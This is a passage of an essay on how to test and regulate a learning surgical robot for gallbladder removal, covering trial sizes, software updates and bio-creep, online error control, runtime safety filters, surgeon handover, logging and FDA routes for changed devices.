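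To need fewer patients, investigators have to count an outcome more common than bile duct injury. If an intermediate outcome occurred in 3% of operations, ruling out a doubling would take about 510 patients per group instead of 5,200. The trial of AI guidance mentioned above uses achievement of the critical view as such an outcome. This measure can change substantially. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports a study by Wu and colleagues in which surgeons who received AI feedback went from achieving the view in 11% of cases to 78%. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, caution that surgeons' written reports of the view are often inaccurate, so a trial should judge it from video. Guzman and colleagues want evidence that tools that highlight the view also reduce bile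 duct injuries.

Achieving the critical view is not a useful outcome for judging the early-cutting robot, because the robot omits part of the view by design and would fail every time, whether or not patients were harmed. The comparison must use outcomes on which either technique could do well or badly, such as a clip on the wrong tube, a burn close to the main duct, or any bile leak.

Such a measure also needs validation. Researchers would need to know that when a change of technique reduces misplaced clips, it also reduces injuries, and not just that operations with a misplaced clip more often end in injury. ROBODOC improved alignment while dislocations rose, although a surgeon might well have expected a better-placed implant to be more stable. No one appears to have validated a video measure for bile duct injury in this way.

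Investigators could begin that work in a first large trial by recording the candidate measures in every patient. But if both techniques were equally safe, only about 31 of 10,400 patients would have a bile duct injury, too few to validate any of the measures from that trial alone. Investigators would have to record the same measures in several trials and pool the results before a maker could rely on a trial of 1,000 patients for its next change to the same step.

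## How can a system be tested while it keeps changing?

A trial of the gallbladder robot's early cut would take about five years, even if a quarter of Sweden's gallbladder patients joined. That is a normal length for a randomised trial, which *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* puts at about five and a half years from enrolling the first patient to publishing the results. A company that releases a version every five months would release about a dozen in that time. If the investigators test version 1 throughout, they may report on software that no hospital still runs. If they let each new version into the trial, they will report an average over twelve systems, not a result for any one version that a surgeon could use.

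Regulators call this the update problem. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a tradeoff between approving only a locked version, which limits what patients could gain from later learning, and approving a system that keeps learning, which may expose patients to risks that develop after approval.

Waiting for a technology to settle can mean testing it too late. *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) quotes the health economist Martin Buxton: "It's always too early to start a trial, until it is too late." It gives the example of keyhole gallbladder removal, which was in general use before trials showed no benefit over open surgery through a small cut. According to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, most surgeons had already made up their minds by the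 time anyone ran those trials. Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, argued that surgeons should randomise from the first patient.

### Freezing the version

The simplest answer is to freeze one version for the whole trial. The result then applies to a known version of the software, which anyone can load again later. The company can keep developing newer versions in the laboratory, and when the trial ends, the tested version can serve as the reference for judging them.

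Patients in the trial, however, get software with faults that the company may already know how to fix. *Trials of Intervention Principles*, a paper on health apps, proposes that researchers test the principle behind a product and let its developers improve the rest. For the gallbladder robot, the principle might be "clip after clearing half the usual space", and the company could keep improving the camera steering and the grip. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* similarly recommends sorting possible changes into substantial and non-substantial while planning the trial.

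A learned policy is harder to divide in this way than a device made of separate parts. Retraining the network to grip better may also change when it clips. Investigators could check by running the old and new versions on the same archived videos and comparing where each would place its clips. They would also have to be strict about which changes count as minor, since a detail like the uterine manipulator may explain why keyhole surgery failed in the LACC trial.

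### Letting the versions change

Lilford and colleagues proposed a more flexible design, the tracker trial. Their main example was the repair of a bulging aorta from the inside, using a fabric tube on an expandable frame. At the time, these devices were changing almost monthly. In a tracker trial, doctors randomise each patient between standard treatment and whichever version of the new one they consider a reasonable alternative. New versions join as they appear and poor ones drop out. The trial has no fixed size or end date, so a committee has to review the results often.

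Each version gets its own randomised comparison with the standard, but comparisons between versions are mostly observational. A bigger problem for the gallbladder robot is the small number of patients per version. If 5,200 patients had the early cut and twelve versions shared them equally, each version would treat about 430 people and, at an injury rate of 0.3%, injure one or two. If version 12 tripled the injury rate and the other eleven were as safe as full dissection, the early-cut group would have about 18 injuries and the control group about 16. The trial would look reassuring even though the version on sale at the end was dangerous.

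Lilford and colleagues propose pooling data from versions that share a feature, to get more evidence from small numbers. In their hypothetical example, combined data on several aortic devices show that one material does badly after a few years, and surgeons stop using it. Pooling every version that cuts early would likewise give good evidence about the early cut, but it would not help with the fault that only version 12 has.

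The comparison group can change too. Lilford and colleagues accept that the standard treatment may become obsolete during the trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, which experts redefined in 2016. During a trial that spanned that change, both the usual care and the definition of the outcome would have changed. The robot's maker can avoid part of this problem by freezing the version that completes the dissection and using it as the control throughout. Changes in the patients, or in how hospitals look for bile leaks, would then affect both groups alike, provided the investigators randomised patients to both groups over the same period.

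Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, go further and propose letting an AI system learn continuously during its trial, under constant monitoring. Their proposal is mainly for language models. With a control group, such a trial could show whether patients do better under the whole process of use and updating, which would be useful for a hospital to know before signing a long contract, but it would give little assurance about the particular version used in the next day's operations.

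### Versions that enter and leave

A platform trial keeps the versions separate. Mahar, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Platform trials*, define it as a randomised trial that can add and remove treatments over time under rules set out in a master protocol. They cite a review that found 127 registered platform trials, with 823 treatment groups, by July 2022. The design also works for devices. *The RADx Tech Clinical Studies Core* describes a platform for COVID-19 tests, which could join when ready and leave after completing enrolment or showing poor interim results.

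Surgeons have used parts of this design. The By-Band trial in Britain compared two operations for obesity, and its investigators added a third partway through to keep the study relevant, as Rogers, Reeves and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adaptation of the By-Band randomized controlled trial to By-Band-Sleeve*. *Methods for evaluating innovative surgery* (Blazeby, Berrisford and colleagues, 2015) describes a pilot trial of two standard techniques that included an extra randomised group for a technique that was still evolving. But *Adaptive clinical trials in surgery* found only six published adaptive trials in the field by October 2023, and each compared just two treatments.

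A platform trial of the robot would need fewer patients than separate trials only if the versions being tested overlap in time. Three separate trials of three early-cutting versions would need 31,200 people, at 5,200 per group, while a platform trial with one shared control group would need 20,800. If it recruited a quarter of Swedish patients, the platform trial would still take nearly ten years, and the company would have replaced all three versions by then. If the trial could instead use a validated outcome that occurs in 3% of operations, it would need about 510 patients per group and finish in about a year. Keeping up with software changes therefore depends largely on finding such an outcome.

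When versions are tested one after another, reusing control patients from earlier years can make a newer version look better than it is, because surgeons and hospitals may have improved since then. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* covers ways to correct for this, but any correction depends on assumptions about how results changed over time. For a deviation that could injure bile ducts, only control patients from the same period should count.

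### How small losses add up

Most updates will never get a large trial. The company will want to compare each one with the version already in use and release it if it isn't much worse. Suppose that 95% of operations are free of complications and that each update is allowed to be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the last version. Six updates could bring the figure down to 92% without any of them breaking the rule.

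A single trial offers some protection against this. An update that is 0.5 points worse would pass a non-inferiority test only about 2.5% of the time. One that is 0.25 points worse would pass a bit over a quarter of the time if the trial had the usual 80% power. But the company can keep trying, and only the updates that pass reach patients. If it tested two dozen updates that were each 0.25 points worse, about six would pass, and together they would make the system 1.5 points worse.

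In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared rules for approving them. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To pass a comparison, a new version had to be no more than 5 points worse on either score and better on at least one.

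In the first simulation, each proposed version was slightly worse on one score and better on the other by half as much, and the score that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposals improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better on both scores than the version in use. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the first two simulations and the average sensitivity over the third.

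| What a new version is compared with | Slow decline | Rises and falls | Rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; no updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Nothing; every update allowed | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

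As the program slowly declined, about nine updates passed when each was compared only with the previous version, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this, but once the program had improved, later versions could lose most of the gain and still pass.

The rule in the bottom row compares each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. Because the original is always among them, the losses cannot add up to more than one margin unless a test gives a wrong result. The rule also limits wrong results with a budget, which in the simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, which is restored once those tests are old enough. These safeguards also delay good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement, the rule approved about three updates in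 20 rounds, and average sensitivity was nearly 4 points lower than if every proposal had been approved immediately.

These results depend on patients staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change over time, the cautious rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the error guarantees of such methods hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Hospitals that first use the gallbladder robot on easy cases and later on inflamed ones would break that condition.

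Feng and colleagues also studied only software that informs doctors, not software that treats patients. Their simulated programs usually received hundreds of new cases with known answers in every round, whereas one test of the robot's injury rate needs thousands of operations. The warning about drift still applies to surgery, because it follows from simple addition, but approval would probably be slower than in some of the simulations. Even for diagnostic software, Feng and colleagues doubt that automatic approval can go on indefinitely, and they suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

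### Twenty useless updates

A company can also approve a useless update by chance. If it tests 20 useless updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it knew in advance that there would be exactly 20, it could divide 5% by 20 and set each test so that a useless update had only a 0.25% chance of passing, which would keep the overall risk below 5%. But a company that updates its software for years doesn't know how many updates it will test, so it can't set the threshold this way.

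Online hypothesis testing deals with this situation. The tests arrive one at a time, and the analyst sets the threshold for each without knowing how many will follow. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review 15 years of such methods. One simple way is to give each test a shrinking share of the total error allowance α. For test number *r*, the threshold could be

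α*ᵣ* = 6α / (π²*r*²).

The thresholds never add up to more than α, however many tests there are. If α is 5%, the first update must pass at a threshold of 3.0%, the second at 0.76% and the tenth at 0.03%. The tenth trial would need about two and a half times as many patients as the first to have the same chance of detecting a real improvement.

Other methods are less strict with later updates. In alpha-investing, each test uses up part of the allowance, but a success restores some of it, so a company with a run of real improvements can keep testing at reasonable thresholds. In exchange, several of these methods control only the false discovery rate, the expected share of approved updates that are useless. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) cites the argument that regulators would not accept this, and develops a method that limits the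 chance of even one false approval while allowing interim analyses.

In simulations for *Online error control for platform trials*, Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022) found that testing 20 useless treatments at 2.5% each, without correction, gave at least one false positive up to 40% of the time. They also reanalysed seven results from STAMPEDE, a British platform trial in prostate cancer. Without correction, three treatments passed at 2.5%. Of the eight online correction methods, five passed only the drug abiraterone, two passed no treatments, and one passed both abiraterone and the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Docetaxel had a p-value of 0.006, which would convince most readers of an ordinary trial.

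Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should correct for multiple testing when the treatments are unrelated, since nobody corrects one company's drug trial for another's. The case for correction is much stronger when a single company proposes every version, profits from each approval and can propose as many as it likes. Such a company would do better to combine its improvements and test one substantial update a year than to test twelve small ones.

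Recent work on software supports this. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined updates to prediction models that looked better on validation data. On data set aside from the start, 12.5% to 25.6% of these updates were no better or were worse, depending on the collection of datasets. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, but at most 4% among those with a gain above two points. Part of the problem was that the same data were used to choose each update and to judge it. Sunaryono's alternative tests each update on data not used to choose it, and requires the lower end of the estimated gain to exceed a margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. The preprint has a single author and its clinical tests are all retrospective, but the finding about small gains is consistent with statistical theory.

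*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) offers a guarantee that covers the whole life of a system. It concerns AI that analyses data, for instance to decide whether two medicines deliver the same dose to the body. The method freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the right answer is known to be "no". The chance of ever approving a version with too high an error rate stays below a chosen limit, 0.5% in the paper's examples, however many updates the developer proposes. The target false-positive rate was 5%. With weaker checks on updates or none, the actual rate reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other, while with this method it stayed at or below 4.5%.

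Testing needs fresh data because a system can learn the answers to a fixed test. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, a system that answers every stored case correctly and every other case incorrectly. The robot's maker should therefore keep adding new recordings to its archive and retire those already used in development. The guarantee, however, does not transfer to surgery. Sun and colleagues can simulate a study in which the two medicines differ because they can define that difference exactly, but nobody can yet simulate an inflamed gallbladder well enough to know which duct a robot would injure.

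### Sending more patients to the technique that is doing better

All the designs so far keep evaluation separate from treatment. An adaptive system could combine them by trying both techniques and gradually using the more successful one more often. Investigators have done this in trials, where it is called adaptive allocation.

In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) at the University of Michigan used a rule called randomised play-the-winner to test ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. Their patients were newborn babies whose lungs were failing and who were very likely to die. In its usual form, the rule works like drawing each patient's treatment from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. When a patient survives, the investigators add a ball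 for the same treatment, and when a patient dies, they add one for the other. After one survival with ECMO and one death with conventional care, the next baby has a three in four chance of ECMO.

All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional care died. It is hard to imagine a better result for the twelve babies as a group, but it was weak evidence for ECMO because only one baby was in the comparison group. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve died, there was still a one in twelve chance that it would be that baby, who may also have been the sickest.

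Before ECMO, at least 80% of babies with the severe form of one such condition had died, and by 1985 several centres reported that at least 80% survived with ECMO. Some doctors found that convincing, while others thought the data did not justify routine use without further study. More than a decade after Bartlett's trial, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still called ECMO's value for these babies controversial. The British investigators therefore randomly assigned babies to referral for ECMO or to conventional care, and fewer died in the ECMO group. Bartlett's design had given only one baby the worse treatment, but it left the question unsettled, so many more babies received that treatment in a later trial.

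The ethical case for adaptive allocation is still serious. In any conventional trial that finds a real difference, about half of the patients get the worse treatment, some of them after early results have begun to favour the other. A commentary on Bartlett's trial, *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, noted that some observers considered ordinary randomised trials less than ideal for ethical reasons. Palmer, a supporter of adaptive designs quoted in Times Higher Education's *Trials with too much error*, contrasted a lethal disease, where "waiting costs lives", with a late trial of a flu treatment, where investigators can wait for all the data.

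The gallbladder robot's case is much closer to the flu trial than to ECMO. ECMO suited adaptive allocation because the outcome was common, came quickly and seemed to differ enormously between treatments. Bile duct injury is rare and often shows late. If the early cut doubled the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, then after 500 operations with each technique, the safer one would have about a 17% chance of having more injuries and a 15% chance of a tie. A play-the-winner system could easily begin sending patients to the more dangerous technique, and would almost certainly do so if it measured success by operating time.

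Adaptive allocation can also make equally safe techniques appear to differ. In an invented example, techniques A and B are equally safe. The first 1,000 patients are difficult cases with an injury rate of 0.5%, and the system splits them equally between the two. By chance, A looks better, so the system gives it 900 of the next 1,000 patients, who happen to be easier cases with a rate of 0.1%. Overall, A would have an expected injury rate of 0.24% and B one of 0.43%. Analysts can correct this by comparing the techniques within each period, but the second comparison is less precise because B has only 100 patients. To reach the same precision, a trial with a 90/10 split needs nearly three times as many patients as one with an equal split.

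All six adaptive trials in the surgical review kept equal allocation. Investigators should do the same when testing a deviation that might injure bile ducts, and protect patients by agreeing in advance when to drop a version that is clearly doing harm. A robot could reasonably adjust how often it uses each of two ways of holding the camera, because the worst result is a blurred picture that the surgeon can see at once.

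## How can a system be held to the validated technique during an operation?

A trial result for the gallbladder robot applies to the version that the investigators tested, so later patients can rely on it only if the robot in the operating room behaves as that version did. Its behavior could differ if the software learned during an operation, or if a locked policy encountered an unfamiliar scene and responded with movements that nobody has tested. Engineers can design the software not to learn during an operation, but they can only limit what a policy does in an unfamiliar scene.

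### Keeping learning out of the operating room

The basic arrangement uses two separate programs. One analyses data from past cases and produces new versions of the policy, with no connection to the robot. The other, called the runtime, loads one approved version and turns its output into motor commands. Events during an operation can change the policy only once someone releases a new version.

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed example in which a robot had to steer the tip of an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its end, through a 10 mm hole in a silicone model. A coding agent, a language model that writes and edits programs, did much of the engineering. Between trials it could rewrite the policy's code, build training examples, retrain the policy and reword its instruction. During a trial it had no access to the camera or motors. A person set up the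 robot, authorised each attempt, judged the result and held an emergency stop.

Offline tests helped the agent discard bad designs. Its first design predicted the recorded movements slightly less accurately than a standard network did, so the agent replaced it. But a program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded movement had a lower error than either. Someone pushing an endoscope forward is usually still pushing a moment later, much as closed jaws usually stayed closed in the rabbit recordings. A low error therefore didn't show that a policy could steer the endoscope.

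The investigators had suggested lining up with the hole and then advancing. The agent found support for this in the recordings and wrote a policy that pushed forward once the tip had needed little bending for four predictions in a row. The policy behaved as intended in replays of old recordings, but in its first test on the robot it created a situation that was not in any of them and failed all 16 attempts. The operator had to use the emergency stop every time. The endoscope typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds, faster than a person can react.

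The runtime's limit on forward movement did not prevent the lunge, which was a jump of about 17 motor units, well below the maximum of 42. The agent added a limit on how fast forward movement could increase only after this failure, for the next policy. That limit would spread the same jump over nearly half a second.

The agent also used failed attempts to train later versions of the policy. Over four versions, successes in 21 attempts rose from 2 to 8, then 14, then 17. From the third version on, the agent took roughly the last third of each failed attempt, along with moments when the endoscope pushed forward while bending sharply, and trained the policy not to advance there. A comparison policy that learned only from its own successes never succeeded more than 3 times in 21 attempts. Ng and colleagues also changed the instructions and motor settings along the way, so they don't claim that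 learning from failures caused the whole improvement.

They then froze the fourth version and tested it on pig windpipes not used in its development. In the larger of two experiments, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts. An experienced operator and a novice, steering by remote control, each succeeded in all 21.

If this were a surgical robot, each of the four versions would need its own validation. The maker would also have to freeze the motor settings as well as the network. These settings multiply every command the policy gives, so changing them changes the movement even if the policy stays the same. The agent in this experiment could also propose the runtime's limits, so whoever approves a version has to check those too.

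### Limits on each movement

A frozen policy can still steer an instrument into a duct. To prevent this, the runtime can check every movement before it happens and correct those that would break a rule. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, short for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, use a control barrier function. This is a number, *b*, that is positive while the instrument is in the permitted region and falls to zero at the edge. The runtime looks for the movement *a* that is closest to the policy's choice, *a*₀, and still obeys the rule:

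minimise ‖*a* − *a*₀‖², subject to d*b*/d*t* ≥ −γ*b*.

Here d*b*/d*t* is how fast *b* changes, and γ is a constant the engineers choose. Suppose *b* is the distance to a forbidden zone in millimetres and γ is 5 per second. The instrument may then approach at up to 50 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the zone, up to 10 mm per second at 2 mm, and not at all at the edge. Movements that already obey the rule are left unchanged.

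A second barrier keeps the instrument close to positions in recorded demonstrations. Hu and colleagues need it because the runtime uses a learned model of how the robot responds to commands, which is reliable only near its training data. They prove that the instrument will stay out of the forbidden zone if it starts outside and the model's errors stay within the range they measured.

The method was tested in a simulator on four tasks, such as picking up a needle, with a sphere or a cylinder as the forbidden zone. A policy trained by reinforcement learning entered the zone in 50% to 98% of runs without the filter, depending on the task, and in none with it. Results were more mixed for other policies, including one trained by imitation that still entered the zone in up to 18% of runs with the filter. On the needle-picking task, the filter kept that policy almost entirely out of the zone, but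 the policy completed the task without a violation in only 12% of runs, compared with a 99% success rate when there was no forbidden zone.

On a real da Vinci research robot, the unfiltered policy entered the zone in all ten trials and the filtered policy in none. By the formula used earlier for perfect scores, ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, but the difference between the two policies is far too large to be due to chance.

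Deciding where to put the zone is a harder problem for the gallbladder robot. Hu and colleagues set the shapes by hand and leave finding them from camera images to future work. The obvious place for a zone is around the main bile duct, but fat and scar tissue often hide the duct, and surgeons dissect partly to find it. If the software marked the wrong tube, the filter would protect that tube and let the scissors reach the main duct.

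### Limits that change with the stage of the operation

Some movements are safe at one stage of an operation and dangerous at another. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated injections under the retina, using an action contract, which is a fixed set of rules for each phase. While the needle is being aimed, the policy may move and turn it freely. Once the controller has accepted the needle's line, the contract sets all sideways and turning movements to zero. Close to the target, it also restricts forward movement and finally stops it.

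Across 1,500 simulated tasks, adding the contract to an otherwise unchanged network raised the share completed from 12% to 90% and reduced the share with a serious violation from 3.3% to zero. The simulator does not model how tissue deforms or pushes back, and the researchers say their checks do not establish physical or clinical safety.

A contract suits the gallbladder robot better than a forbidden zone does, because the critical view is a rule about what must happen before cutting. The runtime could disable the clip applier and scissors until the surgeon confirmed the view. This would stop a policy from cutting early, regardless of why it had learned to.

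The runtime needs a reliable source for which phase the operation has reached. In the retinal simulator, the task's logic supplies this information. A contract that relied on a program like the rabbit robot's, which often misidentified the phase from the camera image, could unlock the scissors too early. For now, the surgeon should confirm the phase, preferably from a view that a second person can check.

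### A worse technique inside every limit

Even with all these limits, the robot could still change its technique for the worse. It might clear a little less tissue than before and ask for confirmation sooner. Most of the partial views it showed would be of the right tubes, and a busy surgeon might get used to accepting them. The scissors would stay locked until the surgeon confirmed, and the instruments would stay out of every forbidden zone, but the robot would be cutting patients' tubes before the view was complete.

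Stitch spacing in the STITCH trial is a simpler example. Neither spacing would have broken a rule about where a needle may go, but the wider one led to more hernias.

The maker can add limits that describe the technique itself, such as a minimum area the system must clear before asking for confirmation. Such limits are worth adding wherever the camera can reliably measure the quantity involved. But engineers can write them only for features they already know are important. If a worse technique stays within all the limits, engineers can detect it only from patients' results.

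### When the validated technique does not fit

Strict limits also create a risk, because they hold the robot to the validated technique even in patients for whom that technique is wrong. Scarring may make the critical view impossible, or an artery may start to bleed. The robot could then stop, hand over to the surgeon, propose a different course for the surgeon to approve, or act alone.

Stopping is the simplest option to build, but it isn't always safe. An instrument that freezes while holding tissue aside may do no harm, but one that freezes with a clip half closed might tear a vessel. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* (2026) relates a company founder's account of a mouse experiment in which an AI agent controlled a motorised rig that injected a gene therapy into the brain. The rig's safety check blocked a movement to 34 mm because its range ended at 30 mm. After a second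 attempt, the agent declined to try again. The needle was still at its starting reference point, so stopping there carried little risk. Another AI model had declined to perform the live procedure on the grounds that an interruption could leave the mouse with a needle in its brain. The maker of a surgical robot therefore has to define and test a safe way to stop for each phase of an operation.

The movement was blocked because people had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, and the controller no longer had an accurate position for it. Handing control back to a robot can evidently be as risky as taking it away, so the robot should recheck its position and the phase before it resumes.

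Having the robot propose a change suits problems that leave the surgeon a few minutes to think, such as a third tube entering the gallbladder. The surgeon keeps the decision, as did the veterinarian in the mouse experiment, who approved every irreversible step. But an untested idea is still untested after the surgeon approves it. If the robot proposes an X-ray with dye, or removing only part of the gallbladder, the surgeon can draw on existing evidence about those options. If it proposes something new, the surgeon would have to decide whether to try it for the first time in a person, during a difficult operation and with little time to examine the reasoning. Trying it could be justified only when every known option looks worse, as it sometimes is when surgeons improvise. It would be sensible to restrict the robot's proposals to a list of options that surgeons already use.

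The case for letting the robot act alone is strongest when delay is more dangerous than a mistake and the action is easy to undo. Pressing gauze on a bleeding vessel meets both conditions, but clipping in a pool of blood does not, because the robot might close the bile duct along with the artery. Surgeons also routinely press on bleeding vessels, so the maker can test this beforehand like any other step. If the maker tests emergency responses this way, the robot should rarely need to invent a technique.

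The table suggests how these rules might look for the gallbladder robot. Each response would need its own testing.

| Problem | The robot's first response | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| The camera picture is lost | Holds still without releasing tissue | Restores the picture or takes over |
| Scarring still hides the ducts after a set time | Stops dissecting and hands over | Chooses another operation, such as removing part of the gallbladder |
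| A third tube enters the gallbladder | Keeps the clip applier locked and proposes an X-ray with dye | Approves the X-ray or takes over |
| An artery bleeds | Presses on it and calls the surgeon | Controls the bleeding, by open surgery if necessary |

Handing over when scarring hides the ducts also preserves the warning that a failed critical view gives, which the early cut would lose.

### How quickly a surgeon can take over

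Either the surgeon or the robot can trigger a handover. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that if this is left to the surgeon, they must watch continuously and correctly predict what the robot will do next. If the robot triggers the handover, it needs some measure of its own uncertainty.

*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such measure. The policy plans a sequence of movements from a random starting point, and the software generates a second plan from a slightly different one. Where the two plans diverge, the software drops the rest of the sequence and plans again from a new image. On a practice model, this method succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at handling needles and 16 of 20 at handling tissue, while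 an existing method succeeded in 11 of 20 at each. With so few trials, even the larger gain could be due to chance. Divergence between the plans could also be used to call a surgeon, but it would miss mistakes that both plans share, as might happen if the policy mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct.

Surgeons can't be the safeguard against fast errors. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second will reach a duct 5 mm away in half a second. Only the runtime can stop it in that time, which is a good reason to make the robot pause before every clip and cut. Surgeons are better placed to handle problems that develop over many seconds or minutes.

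Even then, experience may not make people step in sooner. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices supervising a navigating robot intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until it ran into an obstacle but then guided it away from trouble more reliably. Waiting is reasonable when the robot can back out of a tunnel, but a surgeon who waited in the same way might step in after the duct had been cut. Training for supervisors should therefore probably include practice at interrupting a robot that still appears to be doing well.

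The best timing data are for a different kind of handover, undocking, in which the team has to move the robot away from the patient. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, report that surgeons abandon the robotic approach in about 1% of operations, and that there is no widely used standard protocol for doing so in an emergency. In the simulated emergencies of *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system. Over three rounds of training, teams reduced the time they needed to begin chest compressions from 58 to 32 seconds.

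Practice also speeds up the switch to open surgery. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study by Zattoni and colleagues in which 20 simulations cut the time needed by 55%. Slower switches had more errors, mostly steps done in the wrong order. *When seconds matter* reports that chest surgery teams completed the critical steps more consistently after training with checklists.

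These figures are probably optimistic for the gallbladder robot. The surgeons in these simulations were used to controlling the robot themselves, whereas a surgeon who has been supervising a learned policy must first work out what it has dissected and which tube it is holding. None of these studies timed a takeover from a learned policy. Until one does, the supervising surgeon should sit at the console with the controls in reach, and the screen should show the current phase and the robot's label for each structure. The surgeon must also be able to finish the operation by hand, including the difficult cases that the robot hands back, and that ability may fade with disuse.

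### What the robot must record

Video alone can't show whether the system kept to the validated technique. Ng and colleagues had to count emergency stops from records made during the trials, because the endoscope's video doesn't show whether anyone pressed the button. Video also can't show whether a filter changed a movement, or which phase the software had identified as current.

The record in the retinal simulator is a good model to follow. At every step it stores what the policy received, the phase, the movement the policy proposed, each correction and the final command. An independent check recomputed all 96,350 commands from one set of tests and matched every one. You and your colleagues also introduced 2,496 rule violations on purpose. The broken rule could be identified from the full record in every case, from the final command in 44% of cases, and from the outcome alone in none.

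For the gallbladder robot, the record should also include the software version, its settings and limits, and the time of every confirmation, refusal and takeover by the surgeon. The maker must keep each old version, since nobody can recompute a command without the policy that produced it. The policy's proposals are also worth keeping, including those the runtime blocked. If a new version proposes clipping before confirmation in one operation in five and the old one did so in one in fifty, its technique has changed, even if the runtime blocked every early clip.

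Such a record shows which calculation led to a clip, but not why the network proposed it or whether the patient did well. It can also supply the timing of real emergencies, which hospitals rarely capture. If a surgeon approves an unusual step and the patient recovers, that single result doesn't show that the step was better than the alternatives, so the maker should resist the temptation to add the case to the training data straight away. The recording should go back to the offline software as one more candidate, and the robot should start its next operation with the same version as before.

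## What do regulators require when the software changes?

The gallbladder robot's maker has to work out whether it needs permission before it sends a new version to hospitals. In the United States, the maker of a cleared device must make a new submission to the FDA before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or any major change to its intended use. For the highest-risk devices, a change generally needs approval if it affects safety or effectiveness at all. Makers can release smaller changes without asking, as long as they document them.

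The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change needs a submission or is minor. A version designed to clip after half the usual dissection would plainly need a submission. But if the company retrained the policy to improve its grip and tested only the grip, it might not notice that the policy now clipped earlier, and could file the update as minor in good faith.

The rule also covers only changes to the device. If a locked policy clips early in a patient with unusual anatomy, or surgeons dissect less because they trust a coloured overlay, nobody has modified the software, so no submission is due.

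### Clearance by comparison with an older device

A submission does not always involve a trial. The most common route to the US market is the 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device without a suitable predicate can go through De Novo classification if its risk is low to moderate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to establish safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

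Makers can often show equivalence with bench tests or recorded data. The maker of the coloured overlay, for example, might compare it with an older imaging system and use archived video to show that the green marks the tube surgeons had labelled. That would be fair evidence that the overlay finds the cystic duct, but it would not show whether surgeons who use it stop dissecting sooner or injure more ducts. An AI feature can therefore reach patients without a patient trial. This helps explain why most of the surgical robots Lee and colleagues reviewed had no clinical test data, and why the later injury reports about the TruDi sinus navigation system matter beyond that one product.

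Guzman and colleagues give examples of each route. Maestro, which uses AI to steer the camera during keyhole surgery, and Paradigm, which guides spine surgeons, went through the 510(k) route. The Versius and MIRA robots went through De Novo. PMA is still rare for surgical AI.

A robot that controls when to clip raises questions that a surgeon-controlled robot does not, so the first version would probably need De Novo classification or PMA. If it received De Novo classification, it could serve as a predicate, and the company could compare its early-cutting version with it.

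### Plans for future changes

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes to a device before the maker makes them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later release the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly. The law allows plans for any type of device, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar by agency staff, explains that they are optional.

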